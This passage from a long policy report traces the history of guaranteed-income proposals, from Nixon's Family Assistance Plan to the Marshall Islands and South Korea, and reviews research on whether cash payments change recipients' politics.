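The gains would have varied widely by state. Average welfare payments to a family of four ranged from $39 a month in the lowest-paying state to $263 in the highest. For a mother of three in the lowest-paying state, income would have risen from $468 a year to $1,600. Thirty states already paid more than the new federal amount and would have had to make up the difference, so most existing recipients there would have gained nothing. More than two million working poor families would also have gained substantially, since no state gave welfare to a family whose father worked full-time. Most of those families were white, and Nixon was courting white working-class voters. The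 package would have added an estimated $4 billion to federal costs in its first year, including $600 million for training and child care.

Adults who could work, except mothers of preschool children, had to register for a job or training and accept a suitable offer. Someone who refused would lose only their own share of the benefit, not their children's, so a couple with two children could still have received about $1,100 if one parent refused.

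Nixon insisted that his plan was not a guaranteed income. "A guaranteed income establishes a right without any responsibilities," he said in the *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs* (1969) that launched it. In his message to Congress three days later, he wrote that a guaranteed minimum for everyone would make industrious people pay for "the leisure of the lazy". He preferred the word "workfare". Yet in the same message he proposed paying "a basic income" to families who could not support themselves, and in a 1971 speech published by the Miller Center he asked for "a floor under the income of every family with children". The distinction was mainly political, because conservatives might accept a floor with a work requirement if it was not called a right.

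### The argument over Speenhamland

An English precedent from 1795 nearly stopped the plan inside the White House. That year, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland, in Berkshire, set a scale of poor relief based on the price of bread and the size of the family. When a large loaf cost a shilling, a labourer with a wife and two children was due seven and a half shillings a week. If he earned six, the parish added one and a half. If his employer cut his pay to five, the parish added two and a half, so the employer saved a shilling and the labourer lost nothing. The labourer also gained nothing by earning more, up to seven and a half shillings, so the taper was 100%.

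Karl Polanyi, a left-wing economic historian, argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that England's Speenhamland system of poor relief had pushed down wages and productivity and left the poor worse off. Robin (2013) recounts in *When Richard Nixon Met Karl Polanyi* that the White House economist Martin Anderson circulated a report in April 1969 made up almost entirely of extracts from Polanyi's chapters. Nixon was worried enough to ask Moynihan to check the history, and Moynihan's staff surveyed the latest research. Robin adds that few people have noticed Polanyi's qualification that labourers might have been able to reverse the damage if the law had not banned them from forming unions.

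Research had already begun to contradict Polanyi's account. In *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963), the economist Mark Blaug argued that parishes topped up wages because wages were low, not the other way round. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003), by Fred Block and Margaret Somers, is Robin's source for the White House episode. Block and Somers add that many places used the bread scale only in years of scarcity, and that the royal commission of 1834, on which later critics relied, gathered its evidence selectively. Gregory Clark and Marianne Page, in *Welfare Reform, 1834* (2019), compared English parishes and found no sign of the economic damage critics had blamed on the old system.

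Anderson's parallel was weak because Nixon's plan let families keep all of their first $720 of earnings and half of the rest, so a worker whose pay was cut would have lost income. The worry that a wage supplement partly subsidises employers is still reasonable, but it applies to any payment that rises as wages fall.

### 1970: the House says yes and a committee says no

Wilbur Mills, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, disliked the plan at first but came to support it. His committee approved the bill in March 1970, and Nixon called it "an idea whose time has come". The full House passed it on 16 April by 243 to 155, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*91st Congress > House > Vote 222*, 1970).

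Two months before the vote, the Office of Economic Opportunity had released partial first-year data from the New Jersey experiment and announced that recipients were not working less and might even be working more. The announcement helped the plan in the House. But the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the conclusions premature, and the final results did show a small fall in work. Officials had used the early data to promise that the plan would not reduce work, and opponents could now hold them to that promise.

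The Senate Finance Committee did more serious damage in three days of hearings. John Williams, a Delaware Republican, had made the administration calculate what would happen to families who also received food stamps, public housing and Medicaid, the health programme for the poor. In one of his examples, a mother who raised her earnings from $720 to $5,560 a year would have ended up $19 worse off.

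The plan's own taper was only 50%, but families who received other benefits faced several tapers at once. A mother who earned an extra $100 would lose $50 of family assistance and pay about $5 in payroll tax, leaving her with $45 more in cash. If her rent was 25% of her cash income and her food stamps shrank by 30% of any increase, she would lose another $25 and keep about $20, a combined taper of 80%. Medicaid was worse, because a family lost all of it on crossing an income limit, so earning one more dollar could cost hundreds. Most of these penalties existed before Nixon's plan, but he had promoted it as a reform that would always make work pay.

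The committee postponed its hearings and sent the bill back. In June Nixon (1970) proposed to extend the plan's principles to Medicaid, food stamps and public housing. The Senate Finance Committee's *Material Related to Administration Revision of H.R. 16311* (1970) includes new tables, one of them showing how little a family earning $3,000 in selected cities gained from working, and charts of the projected increase in recipients from the existing 10 million. The plan would have added about 13 million, most of them in working families. Supporters saw covering them as the plan's main achievement, while conservatives questioned whether a plan that more than doubled the welfare rolls could be called reform.

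Friedman also turned against the bill, in a Newsweek column that May, because of the combined tapers. The more generous the other programmes were, the harder the tapers were to fix. Smoothing out the losses meant either cutting benefits for the poorest families or extending them to people with much higher incomes. Lampman had called this trade-off between guarantee, taper and cost harsh.

The left opposed the plan just as fiercely. The welfare rights movement demanded $5,500 for a family of four with no work requirement, and campaigned under the slogan "Zap FAP". Many of its members lived in northern states that already paid more than $1,600, so they would gain little and feared that states would let their supplements shrink. In November 1970 the committee rejected the plan by 10 votes to 6, so three changed votes would have sent it to the Senate floor. Some of the committee's most liberal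 members, including Eugene McCarthy, voted with the conservatives.

### 1971–1972: a larger guarantee and a second defeat

The administration and Mills tried again in 1971 with H.R. 1, a large bill that also changed Social Security. It raised the guarantee to $2,400 but abolished food stamps for recipients. It also raised the taper to 67%, exempted mothers from the work requirement only while they had a child under three, and no longer required states to top up the payments.

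| Plan | Guarantee for a family of four | Taper | Break-even income | Work requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heineman Commission, 1969 | $2,400 | 50% | $4,800 | None |
| Nixon's plan, 1969 | $1,600, plus food stamps | 50% above $720 | $3,920 | Yes, except mothers of preschool children |
| H.R. 1, 1971 | $2,400, no food stamps | 67% above $720 | $4,320 | Yes, except mothers of children under three |
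| McGovern's proposal, 1972 | $4,000 | About 33% | About $12,000 | None |

William Colmer of Mississippi, who chaired the House Rules Committee, let the bill come to a vote without amendments on condition that members could first vote on removing family assistance. Time's *The Nixon and Mills Bill* reports that Colmer warned that the country now had to choose between free enterprise and a guaranteed annual income, while Ron Dellums, a new congressman from Berkeley, objected from the left that $2,400 was below the poverty line. Voteview shows that on 22 June 1971 the House voted by 234 to 187 to keep family assistance in the bill. It then passed the whole package by 288 to 132. The first vote is the better measure of support for a guaranteed income, because the whole package included popular changes to Social Security.

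Russell Long of Louisiana, the chairman of the Finance Committee, questioned the bill that August in a speech entitled *Welfare Reform—Or Is It?* (1971). His committee held the bill for more than a year and replaced family assistance with its own plan, which offered government jobs to parents of school-age children and a "work bonus" to those on low wages. Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut tried to get liberals and the White House to agree on a guarantee of $2,600, but Nixon would not compromise.

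Nixon may no longer have wanted the bill to pass. In early 1972 he still gave it his "full support" in public, but in July 1970 his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, had written in his diary that Nixon wanted the Democrats to kill the plan because the country couldn't afford it (*The Haldeman Diaries*, 1994).

In October 1972 the Senate set aside Ribicoff's proposal, with 52 senators voting against it, and then dropped Long's plan. It agreed only to test both plans alongside Nixon's, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Social Security Amendments of 1972* (1972) lists these trials among its changes. House and Senate negotiators then removed the tests too. The House approved the remaining bill by 305 votes to 1.

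### McGovern's $1,000 for everyone

In January 1972, while H.R. 1 sat in committee, Senator George McGovern of South Dakota, who was running for president, suggested paying every American, rich or poor, $1,000 a year through the tax system. This was much closer to a basic income than H.R. 1 was. Tobin was among the economists who had worked on the idea.

Under McGovern's plan, a family of four would have received $4,000, close to the poverty line. With a tax of about a third on other income, the family would have broken even at around $12,000, somewhat above what the typical family earned, so more than half of families stood to gain. The gross cost of paying $1,000 to each of about 210 million people was $210 billion a year, when total federal spending was about $231 billion. The net cost was far smaller, but McGovern could not give a firm figure for it. Hubert Humphrey, his rival for the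 Democratic nomination, claimed in their televised California debates that a secretary earning $8,000 would pay $567 more in tax.

McGovern won the nomination but dropped the proposal in August, in favour of public jobs and a guarantee limited to people who could not work. A television advertisement for Nixon still attacked him on the issue. It showed a construction worker eating lunch above a city street while a narrator claimed that a McGovern bill would make 47% of Americans eligible for welfare. The bill was the welfare rights movement's own, and McGovern had introduced it at the movement's request. When the Senate voted in October, Nixon, who had himself proposed a guaranteed income, was ahead in the election and campaigning against one.

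### Why it failed

Moynihan blamed liberals more than conservatives. In *The Politics of a Guaranteed Income* (1973), he argued that conservatives were bound to oppose the plan, but that liberals could have passed it and chose not to. In his view, they let the welfare rights movement decide what they would accept, and could not bear to give a Republican president credit for something their own presidents had not dared to propose. He also accused social workers and welfare officials of protecting a system that paid their salaries. The committee vote of 1970 supports him, since liberals had the deciding votes. But Moynihan was defending his own plan, and his account is much less convincing for 1972, when the Senate turned down Ribicoff's more generous version.

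In *The Color of Welfare* (1994), the sociologist Jill Quadagno puts race and southern wages at the centre of her account of the plan's defeat. The South had the lowest benefits and the most poor families, so it would have received a large share of the money, yet its politicians led the opposition. Quadagno argues that a federal income would have made Black southerners less dependent on white employers and local officials. Phil Landrum, a Georgia congressman, complained that nobody would be left to push wheelbarrows and press shirts. Most southern Democrats in the House voted against the plan in 1970, and southerners held the key positions on the Finance Committee. Her argument explains southern opposition well, but not so well why northern liberals and western Republicans also voted against the plan.

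The sociologist Brian Steensland argues in *The Failed Welfare Revolution* (2008) that the plan broke down the moral distinction most Americans took for granted between poor people who deserve help and those who ought to be working. Nixon's advisers put low-paid workers and welfare mothers in one programme because both were short of money. Many voters and politicians thought this put workers on welfare rather than raising the mothers to the standing of workers. The administration added to this problem by attacking welfare as a disgrace while proposing to extend something like it to millions more people.

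The rest of H.R. 1 is strong evidence for Steensland's view. The bill lost family assistance but created Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal minimum income for poor people who were elderly, blind or disabled, whom nobody expected to work. The Social Security Administration's *1972 Amendments* calls SSI the final outcome of Nixon's much broader reform and notes that there was very little opposition. Cost doesn't explain why SSI survived and family assistance didn't, since the same Congress had just raised Social Security pensions by 20%, and hostility to cash payments doesn't explain it either, since SSI paid cash.

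## Which guaranteed incomes were adopted after 1972, and which lasted

Within three years of rejecting Nixon's plan, Congress enacted one payment for people nobody expected to work and another for people who already worked. Both have lasted half a century. Most schemes that pay people of working age whether or not they work have ended, lost much of their value or stayed very small.

### What Congress passed instead

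Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which began paying in January 1974, is close to a negative income tax for people who are elderly, blind or disabled. In 2026 a single recipient with no other income gets up to $994 a month, or $11,928 a year, almost the same as the $12,000 guarantee in the earlier examples. The first $85 of monthly earnings doesn't reduce the benefit, and each extra dollar reduces it by 50 cents, so someone who earns $500 a month receives $786.50 in SSI. About 7.4 million people get SSI, roughly 2% of the population.

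In 1974 Congress linked the payment to prices, and it has kept its value. Congress never did the same for the limit on savings, which has been $2,000 for a single person since 1989 and would be over $5,000 if it had kept up with inflation. The programme's most serious cuts came in 1996, when Congress removed people whose disability was addiction, along with most immigrants who were not citizens. A year later, Congress let some of the immigrants back in.

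The Earned Income Tax Credit grew out of the "work bonus" that Russell Long had offered in place of family assistance. Long got it into a 1975 tax cut. It paid parents 10% of their first $4,000 of earnings, up to $400, and fell to zero by $8,000. Congress passed it for one year as a response to the recession, kept renewing it and made it permanent in 1978. By 1993 Congress had greatly expanded it three times, under presidents of both parties. It now pays more than 20 million households about $60 billion a year.

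Food stamps came closer to an income floor for everyone. Congress extended them to the whole country by 1974, and the benefit shrinks by about 30 cents for each dollar of income after deductions. But they buy only food, and able-bodied adults without dependants, whom a guaranteed income would newly cover, can receive them for only three months unless they meet a work requirement.

### Carter's plan and the 1978 hearings

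In August 1977 President Jimmy Carter tried, as Nixon had, to put workers and people without jobs into one programme. He proposed to replace AFDC, SSI and food stamps with a single cash payment, and to create up to 1.4 million public jobs. A family of four in which nobody had to work would receive $4,200 a year, about two-thirds of the poverty line. A family with an adult who could work would start at $2,300, keep the first $3,800 of earnings and lose half of the rest:

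break-even income = $3,800 + ($2,300 ÷ 0.5) = $8,400

The two rates were a response to the complaint that Nixon's plan had treated workers and non-workers alike. Carter's plan was also broader than Nixon's, because it covered single people and childless couples. Carter put the extra cost at $2.8 billion a year, but the Congressional Budget Office's estimate was several times higher. A special House subcommittee approved the plan in February 1978. Al Ullman, who now chaired Ways and Means, opposed it, and its sponsors gave up in June, soon after Californians voted for a drastic cut in property taxes.

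That November Daniel Patrick Moynihan, by then a senator from New York, held hearings on the Seattle–Denver experiment and its apparent effect on marriage. He had already backed away from the policy he had championed under Nixon. "But were we wrong about a guaranteed income!" he wrote in a letter to National Review, citing the rise in family breakdown.

Carter's plan was defeated five months before the hearings, so they can't have caused its defeat. They did make another attempt harder, because the best-known Democratic expert on guaranteed income now thought the evidence was against it. A narrower Carter bill passed the House in 1979 but not the Senate. By the time Cain and Wissoker's reanalysis cast doubt on the finding about marriage, guaranteed income had long been out of national politics.

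### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's dividend began as a way to keep politicians from spending the state's oil money. The state received $900 million from oil leases in 1969 and spent it within a few years. In 1976 voters amended the constitution so that at least a quarter of oil royalties would go into a permanent fund. Jay Hammond, the Republican governor, reasoned that residents who got a yearly cheque from the fund would defend it. The first version of the dividend paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck that down in 1982, so the state paid everyone $1,000.

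The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, which relied on a formula in ordinary law. The state followed that formula for more than 30 years. In 1999 it asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and 83% said no. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the 2016 dividend, leaving each resident $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the money annually, like any other spending, regardless of the formula.

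Since then the dividend has competed every spring with schools and other services for state money, in a state with no income tax or statewide sales tax. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 on a promise to restore the full formula. The 2019 payment, $1,606, was little more than half the formula amount. In 2024 legislators settled on a dividend worth 25% of the yearly draw on the fund, plus an energy payment (Alaska Public Media, *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount*, 2024). In 2025 they set a flat $1,000 dividend in the budget bill (Juneau Empire, *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). That was the lowest amount since 2020, although the fund held $83 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

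High oil prices reopened the argument over the size of Alaska's dividend in 2026. A House committee voted for about $3,800 a person, while Senate leaders held out for $1,000, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). With roughly 630,000 recipients, the larger dividend would have cost about $2.4 billion, in a year when the operating budget was $12.8 billion. The full House cut it to $1,500 and passed its budget by 21 votes to 19, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The final dividend was $1,200, including $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

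The first $1,000 dividend would be worth about $3,400 today, roughly three times the 2026 payment. Hammond was right that paying a dividend would give the fund defenders, but they have protected the fund better than the value of the dividend.

### Iran, Mongolia and other windfalls

Iran's payments, which replaced subsidies on fuel and bread from late 2010, covered more than 70 million people. The government set them at 455,000 rials a month for each person, then about $45, and did not link them to prices. They cost more than the government raised from higher fuel prices, and the central bank covered part of the gap by creating money, which added to inflation. In 2014 officials asked better-off families to give up the payments, but more than nine in ten Iranians signed up again. By 2020 prices had risen more than fivefold, so the payment bought less than a fifth of what it had at first, and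 its real cost had fallen without a vote to cut it.

The government made similar bargains later. It cut food subsidies in 2022 and paid larger sums to everyone except the richest tenth. In January 2026, during protests over the cost of living, it announced a monthly grocery credit of 10 million rials a person, worth about $7.

In Mongolia, both main parties promised voters a share of the country's mining wealth in the 2008 election. Payments to all citizens began in 2010 and reached 21,000 tugriks a month, about $17. Mongolia borrowed against future mining revenue to fund them because, unlike Alaska, it had not built up savings first. The universal payments stopped around the election of June 2012, and the next government went back to paying only for children.

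Two smaller places have made windfall payments for longer. Macau has paid its residents a yearly sum since 2008, mostly out of casino taxes. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared casino profits among all its members since the 1990s. Visitors provide most of the money in both cases, so few recipients have reason to object to the cost.

### Pandemic cheques and the 2021 child credit

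The United States has come closest to a universal payment during the pandemic, when the government sent out three rounds of cheques in 2020 and 2021. Most couples with two young children received $11,400 in total. The Senate passed the first round by 96 votes to 0. The money went to people with and without jobs, and there was little argument about idleness, since the government had told many people to stay at home. But Congress meant each round as emergency relief, and nobody had to decide how to fund a permanent version.

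The expanded Child Tax Credit of 2021 was in effect a guaranteed income for households with children, and many Democrats meant it as the start of something permanent. The expansion raised the credit from $2,000 a child to $3,600 for those under six and $3,000 for older ones. For the first time, parents with no earnings could receive the full amount, and half of it arrived in monthly instalments. A family with children aged four and eight got $550 a month from July to December.

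Child poverty, measured after taxes and benefits, fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest on record. The cheques contributed to the fall. The Census Bureau estimated that without the larger child credit the rate would have been 8.1%, so the expansion kept about 2 million children out of poverty. The rate rose to 12.4% in 2022, after the cheques and the larger credit had ended.

Democrats had written the expansion to last one year, partly because each year cost over $100 billion, and they expected that no one would dare to take it away. The House voted to extend it in November 2021, but no Republican senator would support the bill, so it needed all 50 Democrats. Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused because he objected to the cost of the wider package and wanted a work requirement for parents. Congress raised the credit to $2,200 in 2025 but kept the rule that parents need earnings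 to receive it, so the poorest families again get nothing.

### Ontario, Cook County and the state bans

Ontario's Liberal government began a pilot in 2017 for about 4,000 people on low incomes and planned to pay them for three years. The Progressive Conservatives indicated before the 2018 election that they would let it finish, but they cancelled it within weeks of winning, calling the cost unsustainable. Payments stopped in March 2019. Recipients went to court, but the judges held that the government could decide how to spend public money. No statute entitled the recipients to the full three years of payments.

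Most of the recent American pilots also had a deadline, because much of their money came from federal pandemic aid, which local governments must finish spending by the end of 2026. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, used $42 million of this aid to pay 3,250 households $500 a month for two years. Payments ended in January 2025, according to the county. In November 2025 the county board approved $7.5 million to continue the programme. The money comes from the county's "equity fund", according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Cook County continues guaranteed income program in 2026 budget*. Supporters described the programme as the first permanent one run by a county in the United States.

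A year later the county had still not started the promised programme. On 19 November 2026 the board raised the funding to $12.5 million, Tramil and Hobbs report in *Cook County made history on guaranteed income* (2026). They belong to the group of residents that campaigned for it, and their essay urges the county to deliver. At $500 a month, $12.5 million would support about 2,080 households for a year, or about one in a thousand of the county's households, before administrative costs. An increase in a difficult year is encouraging for supporters, but the county had closed a $550 million budget gap with one-off measures. "We're only able to do this once," the board's president, Toni Preckwinkle, said in WTTW News' *No Tax Hikes or Layoffs Needed to Close Cook County’s $550M Gap* (2026).

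Elsewhere, states have stopped local governments from trying guaranteed incomes. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have banned local cash payments that come without a work requirement, and Democratic governors vetoed similar bills in Arizona and Wisconsin. In Texas, the attorney general sued Harris County, which includes Houston, over a plan to pay about 1,900 poor households $500 a month. The state's supreme court blocked the plan in 2024, before the county had paid anyone. Congress could still create a national scheme, but these measures keep cities from setting examples in the places where voters are most sceptical.

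### Ireland, the Marshall Islands and South Korea

Ireland has turned a pilot into what its government calls a permanent scheme. From August 2022 to February 2026 it paid 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year. The Cabinet then approved a successor with the same payment and number of places, in three-year cycles (RTÉ's *Details announced for permanent Basic Income for the Arts scheme*). The first budget is €18.27 million, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Minister O’Donovan invites applications for the New Basic Income for the Arts*. This would cover about 28 weeks of payments, as a full year would cost €33.8 million.

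The scheme has been slow to start. More than 10,000 people applied by May 2026, but the government had approved only 780 by mid-October and about 450 more a month later, according to *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'* (Loughlin, 2026). At the start of December the total was 1,247. The remaining places won't be filled until officials finish with the appeals, and some artists will get nothing until 2027, according to *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) makes the sharper criticism that although the programme is permanent, each artist's payments end after three years, as they would in a pilot.

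The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, has the best claim to having a national basic income. In November 2025 it began quarterly payments to every citizen living there. The first was $201.92 (Johnson, *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’*). The payments total about $800 a person each year and are partly meant to discourage emigration (RNZ, *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*). The money comes from a trust fund that the United States set up under a treaty between the two countries.

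So nobody in the country pays a new tax for it. But the payments cost more than 8% of GDP, nearly as large a share as giving every American adult $12,000 would take in the United States. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the International Monetary Fund has warned that the payments could crowd out other spending. If the trust fund has a few bad years, the government will have to choose between the payments and public services, much as Alaska does. It has not yet faced that choice or a national election, which is due in 2027.

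South Korea's scheme is growing fastest. Since February 2026, residents of ten shrinking rural counties have each received 150,000 won (about $100) a month, whatever their income. The payments are vouchers for local shops, not cash, so they are not strictly a basic income. By the end of October, 17 of the 69 counties the government classes as losing population were taking part, and President Lee Jae Myung had promised to add more (The Korea Times, *Lee visits southeastern province to inspect pilot basic income scheme*, 2026). Lee, a long-standing supporter of basic income, introduced a payment of 1 million won a year for 24-year-olds in 2019, when he was governor of Gyeonggi province. In September 2026, 25 of the province's 31 municipalities planned to keep that payment even though their share of the cost was rising to 70%, according to Choi's *Gyeonggi Youth Basic Income* (2026).

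The population of the first ten counties rose by 4.7% between September 2025 and May 2026, Herald Business reports. Some newcomers probably came from other struggling counties, which would be no gain for the country as a whole. The same article cites an estimate that a nationwide rural scheme would cost 5 trillion won a year. At current payment rates, that would cover about 2.8 million people, or 5% of South Koreans. The pilot runs only to the end of 2027 and has no permanent legal basis. Local governments pay much of the cost, and a planned expansion would more than double their total spending even if the national government paid a larger share, according to an analysis described in *농촌 기본소득 1.2조 확대에 재정부담 우려* (김, 2026). According to the same analysis, expanding before the evaluation is finished would make the results harder to test.

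### What separates the schemes that lasted

| Scheme | Who is covered | Source of money | Legal basis | Usual case for paying them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, since 1974 | Poor elderly, blind or disabled people | General taxes | Permanent law | They can't be expected to work | Lasted, value intact |
| Earned Income Tax Credit, since 1975 | Low-paid workers, mainly parents | General taxes | One year at first, permanent from 1978 | They work | Lasted and grew |
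| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | Oil fund | Yearly budget vote | They own the oil | Lasted, value down |
| Iran, since 2010 | Nearly everyone at first | Dearer fuel and new money | Subsidy law | They lost cheap fuel and bread | Inflation destroyed most of its value |
| Mongolia, 2010–12 | All citizens | Mining revenue and borrowing | Law | They own the minerals | Ended |
| US pandemic cheques, 2020–21 | Most residents | Borrowing | One-off laws | The shutdown was nobody's fault | Ended as planned |
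| Child Tax Credit, 2021 | Most families with children | Borrowing | One-year law | Children are blameless, though their parents' work was in dispute | Lapsed |
| Ontario, 2017–19 | About 4,000 people on low incomes | General taxes | Government decision | They are poor | Cancelled |
| Ireland, since 2022 | 2,000 artists | General taxes | Government decision and budget | Art has public value | Renewed, in three-year terms |
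| Marshall Islands, since 2025 | Resident citizens | US-financed trust fund | National programme | They share the fund | Too new to judge |
| South Korea, since 2026 | Residents of 17 counties | National and local taxes | Pilot to 2027 | They keep rural areas alive | Growing |
| Cook County, approved 2025 | Not yet settled | County budget | Yearly budget vote | They are poor | Funded, still to deliver in late 2026 |

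In the United States, the argument over whether recipients should be working has mattered in almost every case. Nixon's plan, Carter's plan and the 2021 child credit all included parents without jobs, and none became permanent. SSI and the tax credit for workers avoided that argument. The pattern spans 50 years, but every case went through the same legislature, sometimes with very narrow margins. Canada's experience shows that a benefit with no work requirement can last. Since 2016 it has paid parents a child benefit on those terms, worth up to C$7,997 a year for a child under six in 2025–26. The benefit works like a negative income tax for families.

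Payments seem easier to adopt when the money comes from outside ordinary taxation, as in Alaska, Iran, Mongolia, Macau and the Marshall Islands. Such payments don't reliably last, because governments find other uses for the money. Saving the money before paying it out, as Alaska did and Mongolia did not, probably helps, but that conclusion rests mainly on those two places.

Payments that rise automatically with prices have kept their value better. Shrinking SSI requires a vote to cut it, while inflation reduced the value of Iran's payments without one. A permanent law does not guarantee payment. Brazil passed one in 2004 that promised every citizen a basic income, in stages, but has never paid it to everyone. Congress first passed both the tax credit for workers and the larger child credit for one year, then renewed only the one that required work.

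The record only weakly supports the claim, often made by supporters of basic income, that paying everyone protects a scheme because the middle class will defend it. Universality may be why Alaska has trimmed its dividend rather than abolished it. But Mongolia's universal payment lasted two years, while SSI, which covers about one person in fifty, has survived for more than 50 years.

Cases of a pilot leading to a lasting scheme are even rarer. Ireland's pilot led to a small one, and Cook County has so far only secured funding. Ireland's is also the only current scheme in the table that pays enough to live on to people who could work, and it has 2,000 places in a country of more than 5 million.

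## Whether receiving the money changes people's politics

Supporters of guaranteed income sometimes hope that a scheme would last once it started, because recipients would fight to keep it. This hope rests on three separate claims: that cash makes people vote and take part in politics more, that it changes what they want from government, and that it turns recipients into a bloc that defends the programme.

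In the best experiment on the subject, $1,000 a month from a charity did not lead adults to vote more and hardly changed their views on policy. There is much less evidence on whether people would defend a permanent payment from their own government.

### Voting and political activity

Richer people vote more than poorer people in most Western democracies. Henry Brady, Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman argued in *Beyond SES* (1995) that this is partly because money and free time make it easier to follow politics and take part, an explanation they called the "resource model". The OpenResearch trial gave its recipients more of both for three years, so it was a good test of the model.

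Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*. They had listed their measures in advance in a plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, which made it harder to pick out only the striking findings afterwards. They took turnout from official records, so it didn't depend on people's memory or honesty. Surveys covered eight other activities, such as signing petitions, going to rallies and contacting politicians. The surveys also measured how closely people followed the news and whether they knew that John Roberts was chief justice.

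The payments had no effect on turnout, other political activity or engagement. Broockman told the broadcaster Chris Hayes that the turnout result was a "pretty precise zero". The margin of error excludes an effect as large as the usual turnout gap between richer and poorer people, so at least part of that gap must have causes other than income itself, such as education or growing up with parents who vote.

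A small effect is still possible. With 1,000 recipients and 2,000 people in the control group, a simple comparison of turnout could be off by nearly 4 percentage points in either direction. Adjusting for how people voted before the trial narrows the margin, but the study could still have missed a gain of a point or two.

In interviews, almost all recipients said the money had not changed how much they took part in politics, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. People in both the recipient and control groups who avoided politics mostly blamed its anger and divisiveness, their disillusionment, or a lack of knowledge or energy. One recipient started going to political events, but she did so because of a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic.

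### What recipients wanted from government

The surveys asked whether the government should give every American a basic income, raise taxes on people earning over $250,000, and reduce the difference between rich and poor. The payments didn't change most of these views, and they didn't make recipients more conservative on economic questions, although people with higher incomes usually are. Trust in government and support for democracy also stayed the same.

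Receiving cash did not make people more supportive of cash transfers, Broockman wrote when the study came out in December 2024. Rhodes told Hayes that participants ranked cheaper health care, education and housing above cash when asked which policies would help them most. Some recipients thought other people would misuse the money, and often had a particular person in mind. Others doubted that the government could run anything as simple as the trial, which paid them on the same day each month and never made them reapply.

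A few attitudes did change. Recipients rated both their own racial group and others about 2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. They also felt slightly warmer towards their state's governor, especially in Illinois and under Democratic governors. Broockman and colleagues think the money put people in a better mood, so they rated whomever the survey mentioned more kindly.

There is also some evidence that recipients came to value work more. They were more inclined to agree with statements such as "Work is a duty towards society", and they seemed more willing to require adults without disabilities to work or look for work to get Medicaid. Yet on average they were working less than the control group. They may have wanted to show the interviewer that they wouldn't abuse free money. Or those who found jobs during the trial may have credited their own effort. This finding is less certain than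 the one on turnout, but it counts against the expectation that recipients will campaign against work requirements.

### Children who grew up with the payments

The casino payments to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians have no fixed end date and have lasted long enough for recipients' children to reach voting age. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) studied how the money affected parents' and children's voting in US elections. Parents did not vote more, whatever their income before the payments. But children from initially poorer families voted more as adults, which narrowed the voting gap between them and children from better-off families.

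This is compatible with the OpenResearch results, since neither study found that extra money led adults to vote more. Money may matter more while people are growing up. Other research on the Cherokee payments found that children did better at school, had better mental health and got on better with their parents, all of which could make them more likely to vote later. OpenResearch's recipients were at least 21 when they joined, and most of their children were still too young to vote when the payments ended.

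The Cherokee evidence comes from a single community, and the casino brought jobs as well as payments. Even if the same effect occurred elsewhere, it would give little political help to a new guaranteed income in its early years, because a child who was five when the payments began could not vote for another 13 years.

### Fewer conditions and more trust in Finland

Unlike OpenResearch's trial, Finland's freed unemployed people from having to look for work but hardly changed most recipients' incomes.

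Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, matched participants to official voting records. In the April 2017 municipal elections, three months after the payments began, turnout was 36% in the control group and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients. Only 655 of the 2,000 recipients appeared in digital voting records, so the true effect could be anything from about zero to 6 points. The increase came from people whose age, education and other characteristics suggested they voted occasionally. In this group, turnout was 6.5 points higher among recipients in 2017 and still 4.9 points higher in the 2019 national election, after the payments had ended. By 2021 the difference had shrunk to 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

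Recipients also trusted institutions more. In a telephone survey at the end of 2018, they scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group on trust in parliament, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 57% of it. They trusted politicians and other people more by similar amounts, and felt more able to influence social issues. However, only 28% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey. If recipients who felt grateful for the payments were more likely to answer, the results overstate the gain in trust.

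Extra money probably doesn't explain the increase in turnout. Among people who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017, and so gained little or no money, turnout was 5.4 percentage points higher for recipients than for non-recipients. Among those who had jobs for most of the year, and could keep the payment on top of their pay, it was no higher. The groups are too small to be sure of this difference, but it suggests that being free of the benefit office's demands mattered more than cash. Similarly, Joe Soss found in *Lessons of Welfare* (1999) that American mothers on AFDC learned from their caseworkers that officials didn't listen to them, and concluded that taking part in politics was pointless. If this explanation is right, governments could get much of the increase in turnout by making ordinary welfare less demanding, without adopting a guaranteed income.

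### Whether voters reward the government that pays them

Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito studied a temporary cash programme in Uruguay in *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011). They compared households just poor enough to qualify with those just above the limit. Recipients were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one.

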